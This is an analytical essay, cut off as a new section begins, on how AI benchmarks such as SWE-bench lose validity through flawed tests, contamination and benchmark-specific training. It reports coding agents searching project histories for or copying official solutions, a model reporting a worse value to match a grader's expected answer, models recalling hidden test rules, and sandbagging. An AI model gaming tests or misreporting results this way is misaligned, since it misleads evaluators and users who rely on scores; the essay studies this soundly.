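In the extremal form, the measure follows the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A reading test might track comprehension well up to a score of 90%. Above that, most of the remaining questions could have wrong answers in the key, so a further gain would show that a model has learned the mistakes. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sudden and can't be predicted from ordinary scores.

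The causal form of Goodhart's law occurs when an intervention disrupts whatever made the measure correlate with the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, students who do well on one test also do well on another, partly because some are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that skill no longer varies among students as it did, and the two sets of scores probably become less correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models, in which longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer. If a grader has learned to favour length, selecting the answers it scores highly produces longer answers that are no more informative.

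The adversarial form involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. They also connect this form with Campbell's law, which says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". In testing, the second party can be a developer who wants a good launch or an agent that looks for the official solution instead of writing one. The 2022 study left this form out because language models were not yet capable of such strategies, and it includes a warning that its results might not hold once they were. Coding agents now regularly search a project's history for the answer.

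These forms often occur together, but telling them apart is useful because they need different remedies. Bayes' rule helps an evaluator account for luck, but it can't help one who doesn't know that some agents have found the answers.

### The argument against fixed tests

The general claim that any fixed test will stop measuring ability has four premises:

1. Developers know the test or can infer what is in it.
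2. They gain from a high score.
3. Some test-specific gains cost less than the same gain through greater ability.
4. Evaluators use the test for long enough that developers can make those gains.

If all four conditions hold, a developer with a limited budget gets the highest score by spending part of that budget on test-specific gains. Competitors who don't do the same fall behind on the leaderboard, and the score then overstates the models' ability.

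A team can target a benchmark without intending to. It might try ten mixtures of training data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark results, sincerely believing that it makes the best model. Some of that mixture's advantage will be specific to the benchmark. Teams also have an incentive to target the test even if only some gains are easier to get that way. General improvements may usually be a better use of effort, but the first few days of work on getting the answer format right may raise the score with very little effort.

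There is plenty of evidence that high benchmark scores are valuable to developers. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites launch posts that put coding scores among their headline numbers, and a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores were a routine input to choosing a model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review of about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This shows that the score was valuable, but not that the money was spent on anything specific to the test.

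Scores also matter legally. According to Eriksson and colleagues, benchmarks are expected to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. A developer might therefore prefer a low score that avoids extra obligations. The review mentions research showing that developers can make models underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The score would then understate ability, so whether targeting a test raises or lowers scores depends on which scores are rewarded.

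Each premise suggests a defence, and none of the defences is complete.

| Premise | Defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the test | Withhold the items | Developers may infer the kind of item from examples or past results |
| A high score pays | Use results to find faults, without publishing a ranking | Buyers still want a simple number |
| Some test-specific gains are cheap | Write tasks that are hard to pass without the ability | This takes a lot of expert work, and mistakes get through |
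| The test stays in use | Replace the items regularly | New items of the same kind reward the same preparation |

One objection to the argument that a fixed test will "eventually" mislead is that it gives no timescale, and an evaluator needs to know whether to expect one year or fifty. The speed depends on how much a high score is worth and how easily developers can raise it, and evaluators have to measure both for each test. A test may also saturate before targeting does much damage, or it may keep ranking models correctly after its scores have become too high, as some image recognition benchmarks did.

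Another objection is that targeting does no harm when a model can't pass the test without the ability it is meant to measure. A developer who trains a model until it can solve any new 9×9 Sudoku has taught it to solve Sudoku. The score overstates the model's ability only if someone takes it as a measure of reasoning in general, so how much G contains depends on what people want to conclude from the score. If a test asks for a complete, working piece of software and checks it thoroughly, training for it may be hard to distinguish from learning to program. The objection seems right in these cases, but developers can still do harm by neglecting whatever the test leaves out.

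### Real gains in the wrong places

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this neglect as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that do well on every task that matters to society, weighted by importance, but knows only some of those tasks. The evaluator announces a rule for choosing tasks and rewarding results, and the developer then chooses a model to maximise the reward. Performance on a task means true accuracy on that kind of problem, so the developer gains nothing by memorising particular questions.

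A simplified version has two equally important skills, mathematics and law, and a limited training budget, so the squares of the two skill levels can add up to at most 1. A balanced model has a level of 0.71 in both. If the evaluator publishes a test of mathematics only, the developer does best by training a model to a level of 1 in mathematics and 0 in law. The test score rises from 0.71 to 1, which is a real gain in mathematics and involves no contamination, but the average over both skills falls from 0.71 to 0.5.

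Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, any fixed, published selection of tasks can fail like this. Some combination of tasks and priorities will make the developer's best choice differ from society's. The proof doesn't show that the failure is common or large. The damage in the example comes from assuming that mathematics and law compete for the same budget, but scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so training for one skill may often help with others.

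Their remedy is for the evaluator to draw a task at random from a private collection. The developer then has to prepare for everything that might be in the collection, perhaps including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The scheme therefore works best when the developer overestimates how much the evaluator knows. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss is at most

4B × TV

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's expectations are from society's priorities. If law deserves half the weight and the developer expects it to get 30%, TV is 0.2 and the loss is at most 0.8B. But the loss can never exceed B anyway, so the result guarantees nothing once TV reaches 0.25.

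A single task gives a very noisy score, but using more tasks reveals more of the test to the developer. If the evaluator uses k tasks in every round and the developer sees them afterwards, the developer has seen m = kt tasks after t rounds. With N tasks in total, the limit on the loss becomes 4Bm/(m + N), even if the developer started with ideal expectations. When N is 400, this limit is useless by the fifth round if the evaluator uses 32 tasks at a time, but stays useful for 133 rounds if the evaluator uses one. As before, the actual loss may be smaller than the limit.

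An evaluator can recover by finding out what the tests leave out, for example from users' complaints, and adding tasks to fill the gaps. Drawing new items from the same incomplete collection isn't enough. Truong and colleagues tested such corrections in a simulation that used MMLU-Pro results from 48 AI test-takers to estimate eight underlying skills. The evaluator knew only 90 of 400 tasks, and four of the skills weren't used in any of those 90. Without corrections, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With corrections, it rose at first and then fell.

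In the simulation, leaked information reduced the model's overall value to society by only a few thousandths, on a scale where that value ranged from about 0.25 to 0.55. The simulation is therefore better evidence that leaks reduce this value than that the reduction matters. It also assumes that evaluators can correct their tests quickly. According to Truong and colleagues, the well-known evaluation project HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. The worst combination in their model is to publish all the tasks and rarely update them, as many benchmarks do.

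### SWE-bench as a test of the argument

SWE-bench is probably the best-documented case of a fixed test losing its value. Researchers released it in 2023 with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the official fix. Its solution has to pass tests that failed before that fix and tests that check that nothing else has broken. The model doesn't see these tests.

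Many problems in SWE-bench were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each problem, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers soon used it as the standard measure of coding ability. Eighteen months after its release, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that everyone stop reporting scores on it.

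The company had examined 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. For instance, one problem description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, while the tests also covered two others that the official change had fixed.

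The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If these were all impossible and the other 418 were sound, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which would leave only 2.7 points of progress to measure.

Flawed tests like these make a model look worse than it is, unless it has learned their hidden requirements. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that Django, a popular web framework, might have added this parameter around version 4.1. That information is also in the release notes, so this isn't proof that the model had seen the benchmark.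 But the 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months. Earlier models may have solved some of the same problems, so this doesn't show that the improvement was fake, but it does show that the last few points of a score can depend on hidden requirements, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

OpenAI found more direct evidence of contamination when it got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce official fixes or details of problem descriptions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and fix for one problem from its identification number alone. OpenAI didn't report how often this happened, and a model that can recite a fix when asked may not use it when solving the problem. Measuring how much memory raised scores required a test where it couldn't help.

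### How much of the score was memory

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified and tested models on them again. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions and rewrote some of the code without changing its behaviour. For example, a class called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They also ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the original bug was still there and everything else still worked.

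| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Increase in actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

The drop was between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Gemini's was the largest, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest evidence of contamination. Rewording the descriptions made almost no difference, while changing the names alone lowered the scores of the other three models by 6.0 to 7.4 points each. For the two models with a detailed breakdown, more than 80% of the additional actions were used to explore the code. In one case, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

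The disguise might simply have made the problems harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 newer problems that GPT-5.4-mini couldn't have seen in training. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. This control is sensible but too small to settle the question. On Verified, the model had lost about a quarter of its successes. The same loss here would be only four or five problems, and a difference that small could easily disappear by chance.

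Renaming everything also removes useful knowledge. An experienced Django programmer would be slower too if every familiar name had changed, and a company that uses Django benefits from a model that already knows the framework. The 6 to 14 points therefore include both general familiarity with popular projects and memory of particular fixes. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested for such memories by giving models gradually more detailed hints. They found clear signs of exposure for more than 65% of problems with every model, but this includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it might have guessed. For more than 18%, it recalled the actual fix or details of the tests, which is much harder to explain without prior exposure.

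After the problems were disguised, the models still solved most of the ones they had solved before. Even if the whole drop was due to memory, memory accounted for about 8% of DeepSeek's original score and about a quarter of GPT-5.4-mini's and Gemini's. That is enough to change a ranking.

### What happened to SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI chose SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as the replacement. The company had found some contamination there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix. But the next day, a programmer who had checked 100 random Pro tasks warned that many of the tests barely examined the requested change.

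Signs of memorisation also became more common. Ganhotra points out that in April, OpenAI wrote in a note to the Pro score in its GPT-5.5 launch post that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic added a similar footnote about several versions of SWE-bench for Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

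In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. Agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

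Some of the flaws lower scores and others raise them. Strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions cause correct solutions to fail. In one task, the project's own tests contained a bug, so a solution passed only if it made an operator meaning "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". Other tests checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers identified tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

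OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the scores without the broken ones. But the best model's score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. About 69 of the broken tasks had tests that were too easy. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, where a correct solution to the task as written might well fail. It may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, remembered the official fix or copied it, but the totals can't show which.

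The same method shows that broken tasks don't explain the rise. In the most pessimistic case, the best model passed all 249 broken tasks, so its other 338 passes were among the 482 sound tasks, a success rate of 70%. The model that scored 23.3% earlier solved 170 tasks in total, so it passed at most 35% of the sound ones. The success rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled in eight months. With the agents' count of 200 broken tasks, it rose from at most 32% to at least 73%.

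Some of this increase could come from contamination or copying. To explain all of it, they would have to account for at least 168 sound tasks, which is hard to reconcile with how little evidence of memorisation OpenAI had found in February. However, later models may have seen more of the test, and developers may have given them better tools or more time. Most of the rise was probably real progress, but that is a judgement, because nobody has published an experiment on Pro like the one with disguised projects.

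New tasks provide some independent evidence of ability. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven leading models on 100 changes that engineers had written for the benchmark, spanning 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, but the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while three other models scored between 32% and 34%. The changes were never made in the original projects, so the models can't have remembered official fixes. The scores include partial credit and come from tasks chosen to be difficult, so they aren't comparable with SWE-bench scores. Without results for older models, they also don't show how fast ability has grown.

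### Which premises SWE-bench supports

SWE-bench met all four conditions. The problems and solutions were public, the scores were valuable, training on open-source code exposed models to some of the answers without extra effort by developers, and SWE-bench Verified remained the standard for a year and a half. Its scores came to overstate what models could do with unfamiliar code, at least for the models Chen and colleagues tested.

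But there is little evidence that developers caused this by targeting the test. They would have trained on popular open-source projects anyway, because that is a good way to teach a model to program, and the answers came with the code. A developer who picked data to raise the score could have got similar results, and outsiders can't tell from the score which happened. SWE-bench is therefore good evidence that a public test can decay within two years, but much weaker evidence that the reward for a high score was the cause.

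The right defence depends on why the contamination happened. If it was an accident, keeping new tasks and their solutions off the internet should prevent most of it. If developers were trying to raise the score, they would also look for other ways to do so, such as training on large numbers of similar tasks. Pigott has published 24 of the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks with their graders and kept the other 76 private. That protects the private tasks from accidental contamination, but anyone can study the public tasks and prepare for similar ones.

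## How models learn a known test, and how it is detected

Benchmark-specific training, informally called benchmaxxing, is training a model on questions similar to those in a known test. It differs from contamination, where the training data contains the test's own items, answers or grading rules. A model can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the grader. All three leave traces, but most of these traces can have other causes.

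### Training on similar questions

A developer who wants a higher score on a mathematics benchmark can have a strong model write a million questions in the same style and use them in post-training. The trained model learns some mathematics, but it also learns where the answer has to go, how long solutions usually are and which traps the questions tend to contain, and these help little with other work. To separate mathematical skill from familiarity with the test, researchers usually write new questions of the same difficulty and check whether the score falls.

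GSM1k was an early test of this kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write roughly 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorized the questions. However, that likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drop between models.

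GSM8K is now too easy for leading models, so GSM1k is interesting mainly for its method. Its careful matching to GSM8K makes its results more convincing than those of GSM-Symbolic, where Długosz and colleagues traced part of the drop in scores to larger numbers in the new questions.

Evaluators can keep the test unchanged and give every model the same preparation for it, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Suppose model A scores 60% on a multiple-choice test and model B scores 70%, but only B's developer used many multiple-choice questions in training. If both models then train on the same set of these questions and both score 72%, B's lead came from practice. If A reaches 65% and B reaches 75%, B is probably better for some other reason.

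The researchers tested more than 50 open models before and after training them all on the same data. Before this training, models released after November 2023 scored about seven points higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computing power, and the gap was larger on GSM8K. Afterward, the newer models no longer had a clear advantage. Much of what looked like progress in pretraining may therefore have been better preparation for the tests. The researchers don't consider such preparation cheating, but it makes comparisons misleading when some developers do much more of it than others.

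This method works only if evaluators can train the models themselves, which developers of closed models often don't allow. It also measures what a model could do after more training, while a buyer gets the model as it is. And a model that has memorised the answers may keep its advantage.

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, instead changes a test for coding agents. It takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, the benchmark of original tasks by experts, and alters the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. It also changes the official solutions and tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two models on both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

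The researchers made four attempts at each original task and two at each modified one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain drops of 15.8 and 13.3 points. But the difference between the two drops is well within the noise, so the experiment doesn't show that Kimi depends more on familiar tasks than DeepSeek does.

The modified tasks may also be harder because an added requirement gives an agent another chance to fail. If an agent overlooks the requirement in 19% of the runs that would otherwise have passed, its score falls from 83.8% to 68%, even if it has had no benchmark-specific training. Kimi's score on the modified tasks was 81% of its original score, and DeepSeek's was 82%. We would expect such similar drops if the changes made the tasks harder for every model, but also if both developers had trained on similar material.

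A model that finished training before DeepSWE came out would be a good control. If it also lost about 19% of its successes, the extra difficulty would explain the drop. Qin and colleagues report no such control and conclude only that frontier models may overfit to specific benchmarks. Another option would be to remove requirements from tasks. This should make them easier, so a model that did worse would probably be repeating what it had learned.

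### Reasoning about a grader

Other evidence comes from the reasoning that agents write while they work. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports on 2,544 runs of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on the company's biology benchmarks. In about 61% of runs, the model mentioned a grader or an official solution, or speculated about how the question was created. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, between 10% and 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5. In one run, K3 got a top result of 17.49 but reported 17.45 because that was the value for the answer it thought the question's author intended.

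LatchBio also compared two versions of a test, one with instructions that made it obvious that it was an evaluation and one that didn't mention an evaluation. K3 showed signs of thinking about an evaluation in 26% of runs with the first version and 29% with the second. This suggests that the habit comes from the model's training rather than the wording of the tasks. Reinforcement learning with automatic graders could easily produce it, since a model scores higher if it works out what the grader rewards.

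But these are keyword counts, and a phrase like "reference implementation" also appears in ordinary programming. LatchBio acknowledges that other models may think about graders as much without writing it down. The habit didn't seem to help K3. Runs that mentioned the evaluation tended to score lower and used about four times as many tokens, perhaps because difficult questions lead to both longer reasoning and more guessing about the author.

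K3's scores were also uneven. It came close to the best models on coding but performed more like the older Claude Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's biology tests. This pattern is typical of benchmark-specific training, but a developer who prioritized coding over biology would get the same result.

Scores can also be uneven because developers run the tests differently. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers publish coding results with very little information about their prompts, tools and sampling methods. In the scores published as of September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of GPT-6 in agentic coding and Claude Fable 5.1 was far behind, but Marie doubts that this was the real order. An evaluator who suspects benchmark-specific training should first run all the models with the same setup, as Qin and colleagues did.

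### How many copies of a test it takes

Test questions easily get into pretraining data. People copy them into code projects, papers and forum posts, and a developer who collects trillions of words won't catch every copy. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason. But a model trained on a test once doesn't necessarily memorize it well enough to score higher.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by contaminating models on purpose. They pretrained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) on ordinary text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with full solutions. Models that had seen ten copies or fewer scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped almost to the maximum.

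The models had learned no mathematics from the copies of the problems they had seen. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved at most two of the 5,000, regardless of the number of copies.

The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to commercial models. The largest model in the study trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0007%. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The small models could also solve almost no problems without memorization, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a capable model has partly memorized a solution.

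Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, reacted much sooner than the scores. The researchers fitted the usual scaling formula to the loss on the test set:

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used for pretraining, C₀ and α are constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. E was 3.594 for uncontaminated models, and almost all the models trained on just one copy of the test set had a lower loss. According to the formula, a single copy helped a model predict the official solutions more than any amount of additional computing power could have, but it barely changed how many problems the model solved. An unusually low loss can be a sign that a model was trained on a test, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's score has risen.

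Recited solutions are also easily disrupted by randomness. The temperature setting controls how randomly the program picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. If each token has a 99% chance of matching the memorised solution, a 100-token solution comes out intact 37% of the time and a 400-token one only about 2% of the time. A model that can solve the problem without reciting can word its solution differently and still get the answer.

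A large drop at high temperature might therefore reveal contamination, though nobody knows how well this would work for a model that can also do the mathematics. Contamination is harder to detect this way when answers are short, because accuracy falls less. When the largest model had seen 316 copies, the same rise in temperature cut its accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

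Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of contamination. Training on MATH's separate practice problems helped models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions. The heavily contaminated models improved on altered problems in 14 of 17 cases, so they seem to have learned some mathematics while forgetting the test. Giving all models the same task training, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest, might therefore also remove some of the benefit of contamination.

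### Letting a model continue the test

Researchers usually can't see a company's training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in what a model writes. One older method gives the model the first half of a test question and checks whether it can write the second half. But a model can often guess much of the second half from the first, even if it has never seen the question.

The main method in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, avoids this problem. Qin and colleagues tested four base models, which are models that have had pretraining but no post-training, on 20 benchmarks. The procedure is simple:

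1. Give the model a few solved examples and one question from the test, as in an ordinary evaluation.
2. Turn off the signals that normally end an answer, so that the model keeps writing up to a token limit.
3. Compare any further questions it writes with the rest of the test set, leaving out those in the prompt.
4. Count an item as leaked only if the whole question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the official answer match.

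Once it has answered a test question, a base model naturally continues with more questions in the same format. An uncontaminated model makes these up, but ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out real ones. After answering a question from OpenBookQA, a science test, it produced 15 more in test-set order, and 14 of them matched completely. On HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, it wrote out the next four problems with their official solutions and reproduced the typo "examble".

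The matching rule ignores capitalization and spacing, but the wording must be identical. For programming problems, only the official solution counts as a match, even if a different program also works. The table shows the percentage of items leaked from some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
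| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MBPP | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model is unlikely to write a long question, four answer options and a typo exactly as they appear in a test it has never seen. The one benchmark where this could happen is WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that has read one sentence can guess the other. In one pair, changing "easier" to "harder" changes the answer from Maria to Sarah. All four models produced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the WinoGrande items, but Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as evidence of contamination.

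ERNIE often followed the order of the test set, which suggests that it had trained on whole files and not just on scattered quotations. The other three models reproduced no complete OpenBookQA items, so training on the internet doesn't make this unavoidable. But a faulty filter could have let the files in, and the study doesn't show that Baidu included them deliberately.

Finding no matches doesn't prove that a model never trained on the test. The probe can miss this if the test questions were reordered or reworded in the training data, or appeared there too few times for the model to recite them. The probe also requires a base model that can continue plain text without stopping, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

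### What the adjusted scores mean

Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's scores on a separate, ordinary evaluation, giving no credit for leaked items. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. The table gives the averages over the 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items scored as zero | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.62 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 4.98 |
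| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.47 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K account for about three quarters of its drop.

The adjusted score is a lower bound because a model could have solved some of the leaked items without remembering them. Suppose a share L of the items leaked and the model gets a share a of the others right. Its adjusted score is (1 − L) × a. Without any memory of the leaked items, it would score

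(1 − L) × a + L × b

where b is its accuracy on those items without help from memory. Since b can't be less than zero, the model can't score below the adjusted figure. But b would be zero only if the model couldn't solve any of them. This is very unlikely for OpenBookQA, where the other three models scored between 88% and 96% without reproducing a single complete item.

We can better estimate the likely effect from ERNIE's accuracy on the items that didn't leak. The last column below isn't in the paper but follows from its figures.

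| Benchmark | Original score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on items with no detected leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 (six problems) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | about 50 |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the other items as on the leaked ones, so the fall from 98.6 to 14.2 mostly shows how much of the test it could recite. GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives clearer evidence that memory raised the score. ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others. The other three models scored about 50% on the whole test. If the leaked questions were no easier than the rest, memory added about nine points to ERNIE's overall score.

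Using ERNIE's accuracy on the remaining items as its score for each whole benchmark gives an average of about 84, which would still put it first. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the remaining items may have leaked undetected. The study shows that ERNIE's lead can't be trusted, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

The lower bound covers only the leaks the probe found. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but tests the answers more thoroughly, and its official solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions exactly, but the strict rule counts only 6.1% as leaked because it requires the solutions to match too. Memorized HumanEval solutions could still have helped ERNIE with the rest. When Qin and colleagues counted every item with a matching question as leaked, ERNIE's average fell to 60.93.

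The averages also include the WinoGrande matches that the researchers consider weak evidence. These matches account for about half a point of each model's drop, a third of DeepSeek's total. Leaving them out would not change the order of the four models or the main result.

An agent with internet access may be able to look up a test's answers instead of remembering them. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes research by Han and colleagues in which some models' accuracy fell by 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a website that stored some of the test data. An agent can look up even questions written after its model was trained if the answers are online by the time of the test. Blocking a site can also remove useful information other than the answers, so a log of the pages the agent opened is better evidence that it looked them up than the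 drop in accuracy alone.

### Recall of hidden grading rules

Many agent tasks come with tests that the agent can't see. A model can still learn what these tests require if its developer uses the same tasks for reinforcement learning, because answers that happen to follow the tests' rules get a higher reward. The model can also learn the rules directly if its training text includes the test files. It may later follow a rule that appears nowhere in its instructions.

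Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) found signs of this in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, which used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks through a command line. K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while K3 never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

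Qin and colleagues repeated part of this with Terminal-Bench 4.0, making one attempt per task. In the first setting, the models worked on the tasks without intervention. In the second, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list the instructions it had received. Another language model then checked whether the reasoning contained rules from the hidden tests that weren't in the instructions. In the first setting, it also checked that the rules hadn't appeared in anything the tested model had read during the task.

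| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

The numbers in the first row are small, but if the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

However, a sensible guess can look just like a memory of the test. In one task, the model must write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden test checks that each voice stays within a certain range, and K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges although the task doesn't mention any. But harmony textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, and a musician might well assume they applied.

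Another case is harder to explain as a guess. In a task about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an additional correction to its calculation and had a physical reason to think it might be necessary. It left the correction out because it wrongly believed its instructions forbade it, and the hidden test accepted the resulting answer.

The comparison with K3 also makes guessing less likely as a general explanation. K3 reasoned about graders constantly in LatchBio's tests, so if that were enough to guess hidden rules, it should have produced them more often. K3.1 Pro might still be better at guessing because it is a stronger model. Researchers could check this with tasks whose hidden rules didn't exist when the model was trained. If K3.1 Pro produced those rules just as often, it would be inferring them. The best evidence for memory so far is the experiment in which K3.1 Pro followed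 an old rule instead of the task file, but Qin and colleagues don't report repeating it.

K3.1 Pro probably learned the hidden rules during post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of K3, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that Moonshot used substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of tasks. Neither model's training data is public, so outsiders can't tell whether it included Terminal-Bench tasks. Qin and colleagues also don't estimate how many points the hidden rules were worth, and a model can state a rule and still fail the task.

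### Passing without doing the task

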